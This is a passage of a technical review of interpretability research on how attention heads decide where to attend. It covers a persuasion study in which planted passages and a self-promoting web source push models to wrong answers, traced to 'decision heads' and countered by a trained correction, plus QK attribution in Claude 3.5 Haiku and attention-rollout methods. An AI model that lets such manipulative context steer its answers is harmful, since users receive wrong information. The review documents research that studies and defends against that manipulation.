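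In 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (*Listening to the Wise Few*, 2024) found middle-layer heads whose query at the final token best matches the key at the line break after the correct option. Choosing the option with the best match in a single head was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. However, they used labelled questions to choose the head, an advantage the model didn't have. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also attributes the selection to attention at the last token, in one to three middle layers.

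### Heads that copy the option they attend to

The persuasion study used 489 factual questions with four options. For every question, nine passages argued for the same wrong option, and a matching clean prompt replaced the passage with padding of the same length. Among questions that a model answered correctly without a passage, the passages led to a wrong answer from 34% of the time for Gemma to 63% for OLMo.

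To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched each head's output at the final token from the clean run into the persuasive run. They used a restoration score to measure how far each patch moved the model back towards the right answer. One or two heads in the middle layers of each model stood out, and they called these decision heads. In Llama, the decision head is L17H24 (layer 17, head 24, both counted from zero).

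These heads attend mainly to the ends of the option lines, and their output depends on which option they attend to. The researchers passed each option's vector through a decision head's OV circuit and compared the result with the head's average output for that option. After centring, the cosine similarities were between 0.94 and 0.99 for matching options and negative for all other pairs. A close match is expected whenever one option gets most of the attention, because that option then dominates the head's output.

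If the heads only copy, restoring where they attend should restore much of the answer. The researchers therefore kept the values from the persuasive run and changed only how L17H24 and its counterparts divided their attention among the four options. The total attention on the options stayed the same, so the patch could not work by drawing attention away from the passage. They measured the share of the lost probability that each patch recovered:

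$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{persuaded}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{persuaded}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average probability of the correct option.

| Model | Head | Recovered by its whole output | Recovered by its division of attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 67% | 62% |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 73% | 66% |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 36% | 28% |
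| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 35% | 29% |

Most of each head's effect therefore comes from where it attends. The table covers only cases where the passage clearly changed the answer, so it doesn't describe how models resist persuasion.

The passages in this test described the promoted option without naming it, for example as "the Father of History" instead of Herodotus. They still produced wrong answers 21% to 39% of the time. A head that only copied names from the passage could not explain this result.

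Decision heads also respond to legitimate evidence. In another test, a short context left a question unanswerable, and a longer version supplied the missing fact. Copying L17H24's output from the longer prompt into the shorter one made Llama choose the newly supported answer in 44.6% of cases. Doing the same with Gemma's decision head worked in 47.4% of cases, but the better of Qwen's two heads reached only 6.0%. These heads seem to select options in general, and persuasive text changes which option they select.

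### Reducing the score to one number per option

The researchers looked for a single direction on each side that would reproduce a decision head's scores between the final token $i$ and each source $j$. They chose a unit vector $u_q$ for the query side and another, $u_k$, for the key side, and approximated the QK matrix by

$$W_{QK} \approx \gamma\,u_q u_k^\top$$

where the fixed number $\gamma$ measures how strongly the original matrix links the two directions. The new matrix has rank one, which means that it uses only one direction of its input on each side. Leaving normalisation and RoPE aside, the score becomes a product of three numbers:

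$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j \approx \gamma\,(u_q\cdot x_i)\,(u_k\cdot x_j)$$

They fitted the two vectors by minimising the squared error in the head's scores across all visible tokens, relative to the size of the scores on each prompt. The direction $u_k$ is the option-routing feature, which plays a similar role to the "correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Only the key factor differs between options. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the query factor is 2, and the key factors are 1.5 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney. The scores are 3 and 1, and if we ignore all other tokens, Canberra gets 88% of the attention. If a passage raises Sydney's key factor to 2, the scores become 3 and 4, and Sydney gets 73%. Doubling the query factor can't make Canberra score higher again. It would change the scores to 6 and 8 and raise Sydney's share to 88%.

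The first version of the study stated that the query factor cancels in the softmax. A later version corrects this: like the length of the query in the protein model, a positive query factor changes how sharply attention concentrates but not the order of the options. The factor was positive on every held-out prompt, for all five heads and on both tasks that the researchers used. (The second task was to choose the best of four web sources for a search query, after one source had been altered to promote itself.)

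The approximation is good but loses some detail. On held-out factual questions, about 75% to 80% of its three highest-scoring tokens were also in the real head's top three. For Qwen on the web-source task, the overlap was 64% and 70%. Removing RoPE from the heads' full computation left the same option with the most attention in 94% to 100% of prompts, so position has little effect on which option the heads attend to most.

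However, using the rank-one form partly assumes the conclusion that the keys determine where attention goes. With one number per key, a query can only favour the highest number or, if the query's sign flips, the lowest. It could not pick the second of four options, as the queries of Chinchilla's correct letter heads can. Lieberum and colleagues needed three dimensions to describe those queries and keys. Testing that conclusion requires interventions on the actual heads.

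### Changing the keys and leaving the queries alone

The researchers removed the routing feature from the decision heads' keys for all visible tokens, then added it back at the line break after one chosen option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. They left the query and values unchanged. They repeated this with each of the four options as the target, so if the edit had no effect, the model's answer would match the target 25% of the time.

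| Model | Target chosen, factual questions | Target chosen, web sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 75.9% | 61.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, both heads | 89.5% | 71.6% |

Making the change in the values instead left the rate at 25%, and so did editing the keys along random directions. The keys can therefore determine the answer when the query stays fixed. But eight standard deviations is much more than an option's feature normally varies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the feature a passage supplies. It also doesn't measure how far persuasion changes the query.

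In a second intervention, which started from the persuasive prompts, the researchers trained a small correction to the decision heads' key matrices and again left the queries and values unchanged. Accuracy under persuasion rose most in OLMo, from 49% to 90%, and least in Gemma, from 68% to 80%. Training the same kind of correction on randomly chosen heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models kept 95% to 96% of their answers to clean questions.

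The correction also worked on kinds of argument left out of its training. The passages appealed to logic, credibility or emotion, and accuracy rose by 9 to 45 points on whichever kind the researchers left out. On the web-source task, the correction was less selective. It cut the rate at which Llama chose the altered source from 84% to 37%, but it also changed a quarter of Llama's choices when no source had been altered.

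### From the passage to the option

The keys can change only if something carries information from the passage to the options. To locate it, the researchers wrote neutral versions of the passages that replaced the promoted name with a phrase such as "a person". They kept only the neutral versions for which the model answered correctly, then patched attention outputs at the option tokens between the original and neutral runs. In an earlier test on Llama, masking keywords in the passage had the strongest effect in layers 8 to 12, well before the decision head in layer 17. A variant of the composition score pointed to the same broad region.

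A patch at the option tokens could affect the answer by many routes. The researchers therefore recorded the decision heads' attention weights under the patch and inserted only those weights into an otherwise unpatched run. This reproduced a substantial part of the patch's effect. Applying the patch while holding the weights at their original values removed a substantial part of the effect. The rest must come through other heads or through changes in what the decision heads copy.

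In each model, they then selected eight heads that attend from the options to the passage and affect the answer, and patched all eight together. The table shows what share of the difference in the correct option's probability each patch reproduced.

| Model | Persuasive outputs inserted into the neutral run | Neutral outputs inserted into the persuasive run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
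| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, restoring these heads' outputs from the neutral run undoes much of the persuasion, but their outputs from the persuasive run seldom produce it alone. Some other part of the persuasive run is probably also needed, as in the AND-gate cases. In Qwen, most of the effect passes through components other than the eight heads.

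These heads attend to more than the persuasive keywords that the researchers describe them as reading. From the text of the promoted option, the selected heads give about 40% of their attention to the passage. Of that, 29% goes to the promoted name, which makes up only 5.5% of the passage's tokens on average, and more than half goes to other words. From the line break after the option, they attend more to the passage's punctuation than to the name. The indirect passages also persuaded models without including the name. Attention to a token doesn't show that its value mattered, and the patches replaced whole head outputs, so the experiments don't show which words in the passage changed the key.

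Because of this chain, the final attention map is a misleading guide to what the model relied on. In the example about Australia, L17H24 attends from the final token to the end of the Sydney line and copies that option's identity. The clean prompt contains the same line, but the model does not choose it there. The passage changed the answer by changing the line's key, and the head need not copy any of the passage's words. Tracing the answer requires finding out why that key matched so well, and then following the heads that wrote to the Sydney line back into the passage.

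## Claude 3.5 Haiku: explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Given a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, adds "Sally". In March 2025, Anthropic researchers could show that the model copied the name from its first mention, but not why its attention heads attended to that name instead of another word. In July they published a method for explaining where heads attend, which splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the source position.

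### What attribution graphs left out

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which break a model's computation on one prompt into steps. They first trained a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, few of which are active at any one position. For Haiku, they trained transcoders with up to 30 million features. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

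$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of $t$.

Ameisen and colleagues recorded the attention weights and normalisation divisors from the run and held them fixed. This makes every path between two features linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph includes the OV circuits but leaves out the QK circuits.

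For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that mention. When an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku on a variety of tasks, and some of its explanations remained hypotheses because the graphs don't show why heads attend where they do.

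### Multiplying out the score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap with QK attribution. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which rewrites the vectors at the query position $i$ and the source position $j$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a v_a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c v_c + b + \varepsilon_j$$

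Here $v_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a$ and $g_c$ are the features' activities at the two positions, $b$ is a constant vector that the autoencoder always adds, and $\varepsilon$ is the error it leaves. Substituting both sums into the score gives

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a g_c\, v_a^\top W_{QK} v_c + \sum_a f_a\, v_a^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_c g_c\, b^\top W_{QK} v_c + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + \text{terms with } \varepsilon_i \text{ or } \varepsilon_j$$

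If 100 features are active at each position, the first sum has 10,000 terms. Researchers sort the terms by size and look up what the features in the largest terms represent. As before, they treat the normalisation divisor as fixed. In a model with RoPE, a rotation comes between the query and the key.

The earlier split of the query by component shows which heads and MLPs wrote it. Splitting it by feature shows what it contains, but not which component supplied each part.

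Earlier work had already explored the idea of pairing features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) studied circuits for closing brackets, induction and the name task in GPT-2 small, also using features from sparse autoencoders. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* pointed out that finding features in the queries and keys separately is not enough, because an explanation must also show which query features respond to which key features.

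### Which heads carried an edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if that head affected the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculated a head loading, which is the contribution of one head to one edge of the graph. For an edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\,A^h_{ij}$$

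The loading is large when both features are active, the head attends from $i$ to $j$, and its OV circuit turns the direction of $s$ into the direction of $t$.

This formula requires features at every layer. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers and carry information through several heads. In each layer, the information can go through any one of $H$ heads or stay in the residual stream, so $L$ layers allow $(H+1)^L$ routes. With 12 heads and five layers, that is 371,293 routes, even without counting the positions in between. Features at every layer divide these paths into shorter edges, so no edge passes through more than one head in succession.

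The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that replace the outputs of attention layers with features, but these accumulated more error across layers.

### Two reasons to attend to "Sally"

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the name to the second "Aunt". QK attribution suggests that these heads score a token higher if it is a name, and higher still if it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

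An earlier set of heads makes the second preference possible. At the first "Sally", a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so these heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally". The key at "Sally" can then mark it as an aunt's name. A basic induction circuit also uses K-composition, but here the earlier heads respond to the kinds of word involved. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, although it probably matters when a text mentions several people with titles.

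To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally". They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. The edit had to cover about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not editing, they needed to edit fewer than half as many.

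A variant of the prompt shows two matches working independently. After "Aunt Mary Sue" earlier in the text, Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "token after Mary", and a feature for aunts' and uncles' names matches itself. The cross terms are weak. With invented numbers, the contributions look like this:

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
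|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

A rank-one matrix cannot have this pattern. Its entries are products $u_a w_c$, so if both diagonal entries are non-zero, the other two must be as well. A rank-one approximation, like the one used for decision heads in the persuasion study, would therefore lose one of the matches or add false ones. The actual scores include several more kinds of match, such as one between the constant part of the query and name features in the keys.

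### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for "the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers suspected that certain heads reverse a word's meaning as they copy it. Head loadings confirmed that a limited set of heads carries those edges.

"Opposite" features in the queries help direct these heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed them, the model began to predict "petit" itself and words of similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. So the features that direct attention are different from the "small" features that the heads transform into "large" ones.

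In the multiple-choice example, the model must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carry "B" to the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. Part of the attention score comes from the constant part of the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. A query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency. Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" feature in the keys for option B and raised it in the keys for A or C, and the model's answer changed as this mechanism predicts.

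This explains how the heads find an option that the model has already marked as correct, but only partly explains how the model marks it. The model seems to combine a feature at "1945" for the end of the war with features from the question. Most of the input from other positions is hidden in error nodes, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the marking further.

### Checking an answer without computing it

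Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour in the question is red. It could recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does. Instead, two sets of heads at the colour word compare it directly with "banana":

| | "yellow" in the query, "banana" in the key | "red" in the query, "banana" in the key |
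|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | raises the score | lowers the score |
| Discordance heads | lowers the score | raises the score |

When the colour fits, the concordance heads attend to "banana" and write a feature for plausible properties. When it doesn't fit, the discordance heads attend there and write a feature for discordant statements. Both sets of heads read mostly general noun features at "banana", so the opposite conclusions come from which set attends, which the graph with fixed attention could not explain.

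Kamath and colleagues then raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" one in these heads' queries on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger edits than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because each concordance head checks a different aspect of a statement and all of them must find a match, while a single mismatch is enough to reject the statement. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone.

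The same heads check simple sums. For "18+5=23?", a query feature at "23" for numbers five apart matches the "5" in the key. If the prompt has "6" instead of "5", the discordance heads respond. Again, there was no clear sign that the model works out the sum first. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads, as they are for induction heads. They are mostly negative for the discordance heads, so similar content in the query and key tends to lower the score. Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

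### From scores to competition between positions

QK attribution explains the score of one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose one feature pair adds 4 to the score of "Sally" and 4 to the score of another name, and a second pair adds 1 to "Sally" alone. The first pair ranks first for "Sally", but only the second makes "Sally" receive more attention than the other name. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have to search by hand for the ones that affect how attention is divided between positions.

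In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an approach that includes the softmax. They pass a head's queries and keys through separate encoders and let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number. They add up the pairs' scores, apply the softmax, and train the encoders to reproduce the head's real attention pattern. This work was at an early stage.

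### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

Lee and colleagues compare competing positions directly, without an autoencoder. They choose a property in advance, such as an item's category, and collect two keys for each query $q$: one that matches on that property, $k^+$, and one that doesn't, $k^-$. In the basic design, the two keys are otherwise alike. They then compute the contrastive covariance

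$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Each entry of the matrix measures how much larger the product of one query component and one key component is, on average, when the property matches than when it doesn't. The diagonal entries add up to the average gap between matching and non-matching scores, before scaling.

For example, let $q=(z,w)$, $k^+=(z,w')$ and $k^-=(-z,w')$, where $z$, $w$ and $w'$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. All the products that involve $w$ or $w'$ average to zero, so

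$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank one and picks out the first entry, which holds the property. In larger cases, singular value decomposition finds the number of relevant directions in the queries and keys, and the directions themselves. In small trained heads, the method recovered the correct number as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the two properties apart. With too few, the properties overlapped and the count was wrong.

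They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In filter heads, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' keys within this five-dimensional space moved attention from one category to another far more than swapping them in a random space of the same size. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use information outside the five dimensions.

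To study entity binding, Lee and colleagues used lists that put nine objects in nine boxes. An object's place in the list took up two or three dimensions, while its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either kind of information between keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The keys therefore hold the information used by two of the retrieval methods found in earlier binding studies, retrieval by position and retrieval by word. Neighbouring places may be hard to separate when nine places share only two or three dimensions, which would fit the near misses in long lists.

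The method can find only the properties that researchers think to test. In one example, Lee and colleagues split the scores into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder, which was not negligible.

### Splitting the weights: closing a bracket

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a small model's weights rather than its activations. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents, trained so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any input. The model should still work when the others are removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and an average of 205 matter at each position.

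Each subcomponent reads one direction $r_c$ from the residual stream and writes a vector $u_c^h$ into the query or key of every head $h$ in the layer. Multiplying the query and key sums gives

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} r_c\,\big(u_c^h\cdot u_{c'}^h\big)\,r_{c'}^\top$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. This resembles the sum over feature pairs, but here the pairs are part of the weights and stay the same for every prompt.

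The model's ability to predict a closing bracket shows how such pairs can work across layers. After "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. (Layers count from zero here.)

1. In layer 1, a general query for recent tokens at "v" matches two keys at "<". One belongs to a general previous-token mechanism, and the other responds to punctuation and other boundaries. Attention carries information about the open bracket to "v".
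2. In layer 2, that information helps to form a query for opening brackets, which matches keys at "<". Attention then brings more specific information about the bracket.
3. The MLPs in layers 2 and 3 use this information to raise the logit of ">".

Removing the layer 1 attention outputs at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, and removing those in layer 2 lowered it to 0.02. Without layer 2, the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer favored the correct kind. These ablations show that both layers matter. The evidence that layer 1 changes layer 2's query is weaker, because it comes from gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes and can mislead when a softmax is involved.

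The full graph for this prediction contains 158 subcomponents. Just 14 are enough to predict ">" if all the others are absent, but the prediction fails when certain combinations of the others are present. A small circuit can therefore reproduce an answer while omitting much of what the model needs to reach it, including whatever suppresses competing answers.

### Heads with several jobs

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study attention heads beyond a few chosen prompts. It shows a head's attention across varied text and computes the head's feature pairs on any example.

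One early head in Haiku had seemed to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". These behaviors form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The feature pairs from individual examples had not revealed this cutoff, so explaining several examples correctly doesn't guarantee a rule that predicts new ones.

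Luger and colleagues think the head that selects multiple-choice answers probably has a single, broader job, but they have not found a description of it precise enough to test across all kinds of text. None of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, it uses different features but follows the same pattern, in which the key marks some content as relevant and the query indicates that the model is about to produce it. Some of the key features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but $W_K$ maps them close together.

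Feature pairs can also reveal matches that are not apparent from the words themselves. An induction head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because a query feature for the sound at the end of the line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction. The filter heads in Llama failed to select rhyming words, so whether attention can match sounds depends on the head and perhaps the model.

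Another head attends to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.17, but after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are applied, the average is −0.47.

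On ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Attention features spread over several heads

Several heads may also share one function. Jermyn and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer model with features that each move information through their own mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. In another test, one autoencoder trained jointly on two layers' values needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. Together, these results suggest that attention features extend across heads and layers, but more efficient compression is indirect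 evidence.

The small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is a more direct example. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on almost every token, direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of layer 1. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong.

Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several are viewed together. They report no confirmed case in a real language model. The small model's example does not meet this standard because attention to recent tokens is already visible in its individual heads.

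## Estimating what was read from attention weights

A model computes its attention weights every time it runs, so they are the easiest evidence to get of which parts of a prompt it used. In the persuasion study, though, the head that determines the model's answer attends to the option it selects, not to the passage that changed the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to combine the weights with other quantities from the same run, without removing anything from the prompt or the model.

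### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain predictions began with networks older than the transformer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and compute a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion.

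In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for substitute weights separately for each text, detached from the network that computes them. A film review in their data averages 179 tokens, so there are many ways to average its vectors and get the same yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different weights. They then used each set of weights in a simpler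 classifier that processed every word without its context. On film reviews, this classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. But on hospital records about anaemia, the substitutes did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931).

The dispute was not clearly resolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, while Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argued that the formal objections to using attention weights as explanations were incorrect. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that most of the debate concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers.

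When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a network that computes each vector from one word alone, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This result still matters for transformers because it suggests that attention weights are a better guide to which words influenced a prediction when the vectors have not yet mixed information from several words.

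### Scaling weights by what they carry

Every transformer layer mixes information across positions, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the token there. Attention sinks and short value vectors at heavily attended positions are two further problems, and they often occur together.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that a head copies from each source:

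$$\lVert A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,x_j \rVert$$

A source with an attention weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A second source with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.2, although its attention weight is only a quarter as large.

They tested this in BERT, an encoder whose heads often give large weights to the separator token at the end of a passage. For that token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so short vectors largely offset the large weights. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for the remaining tokens, excluding the one that opens each input. BERT also reads less from common words because their vectors are shorter, not because their weights are smaller. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75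 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight.

Length is still an incomplete measure. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may lie in directions that no later component reads. The correction also covers only one layer at a time, so it can't trace information back to the token it came from.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed mixing by multiplying attention matrices across layers. They average the heads in each layer and add the identity matrix, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward. With $A^{(l)}$ as the averaged attention in layer $l$, the method, called attention rollout, computes

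$$\bar A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \bar A^{(L)} \cdots \bar A^{(2)} \bar A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much of the final vector at position $i$ came from each input token.

Consider a model with three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, the second token gives most of its attention to the first:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

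In layer 2, the third token's attention is $(0,\,0.8,\,0.2)$, which becomes $(0,\,0.4,\,0.6)$ after averaging with the identity. Multiplying gives

$$0.4\,(0.4,\,0.6,\,0) + 0.6\,(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8) = (0.22,\,0.30,\,0.48)$$

The third token does not attend to the first in layer 2, but rollout gives the first token a share of 0.22. Most of this share comes through the second token, which copied from the first.

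Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" token. The effects of these replacements had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. Neither method worked well in DistilBERT, a pretrained model they used for sentiment classification, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

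Both models lacked a causal mask. In a model that generates text, every position can attend to the early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards them. Sinks make this bias much worse. If every later position gives the first token 80% of its attention, each layer multiplies the other tokens' estimated share by $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. After ten layers, that share is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

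*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on generative models and reported a mean average precision of 23.1 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, compared with 73.7 for its own method of manipulating attention. Rollout also ignores the output probabilities, so it assigns the same scores whichever next token a researcher wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a narrower claim for rollout, treating the result as a summary of how attention could spread information, not as an exact account of the model's internal vectors.

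### Information flow routes

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream each supply half of a vector. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead measured how much each part supplied. At every step, the vector in the residual stream is a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, where each $z_k$ is the previous vector, an MLP's output or what one head copied from one source. They score each part by how close it is to the total:

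$$\text{proximity}(z_k, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each part's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all parts. For $z_1=(3,0)$ and $z_2=(0,1)$, the sum is $(3,1)$, the proximities are 3 and 1, and the importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

The search starts from the final vector at the last position, keeps every part whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold, and then does the same for the vectors those parts came from. A head's contribution from source position $j$ is $A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$, so an attention sink with a short value vector is assigned little importance.

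In GPT-2's name task, the routes mostly ran through heads that patching had already identified. They also included heads that are active on any prompt, which Ferrando and Voita removed by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names. The method took 5 seconds on a task that took ACDC, an automated search based on patching, 8 minutes. It also works without an altered prompt, so they could apply it to ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, heads that attend to the previous token or join the fragments of a word were among the most important in their layers.

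The proximity rule can miss a part that changes the result but opposes most of it. If $z_1=(4,0)$ and $z_2=(-1,1)$, the sum is again $(3,1)$, but $z_2$ gets a score of zero even though it supplies the whole second entry. Like rollout, the method gives the same scores whichever output token is being studied.

### UNPACK: every component as a lookup

UNPACK, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives signed scores for a chosen output token. It treats attention heads and MLPs as the same operation, a lookup with the form

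$$\text{output} = \phi(S)\,U = \sum_e \phi(S)_e\, U_e$$

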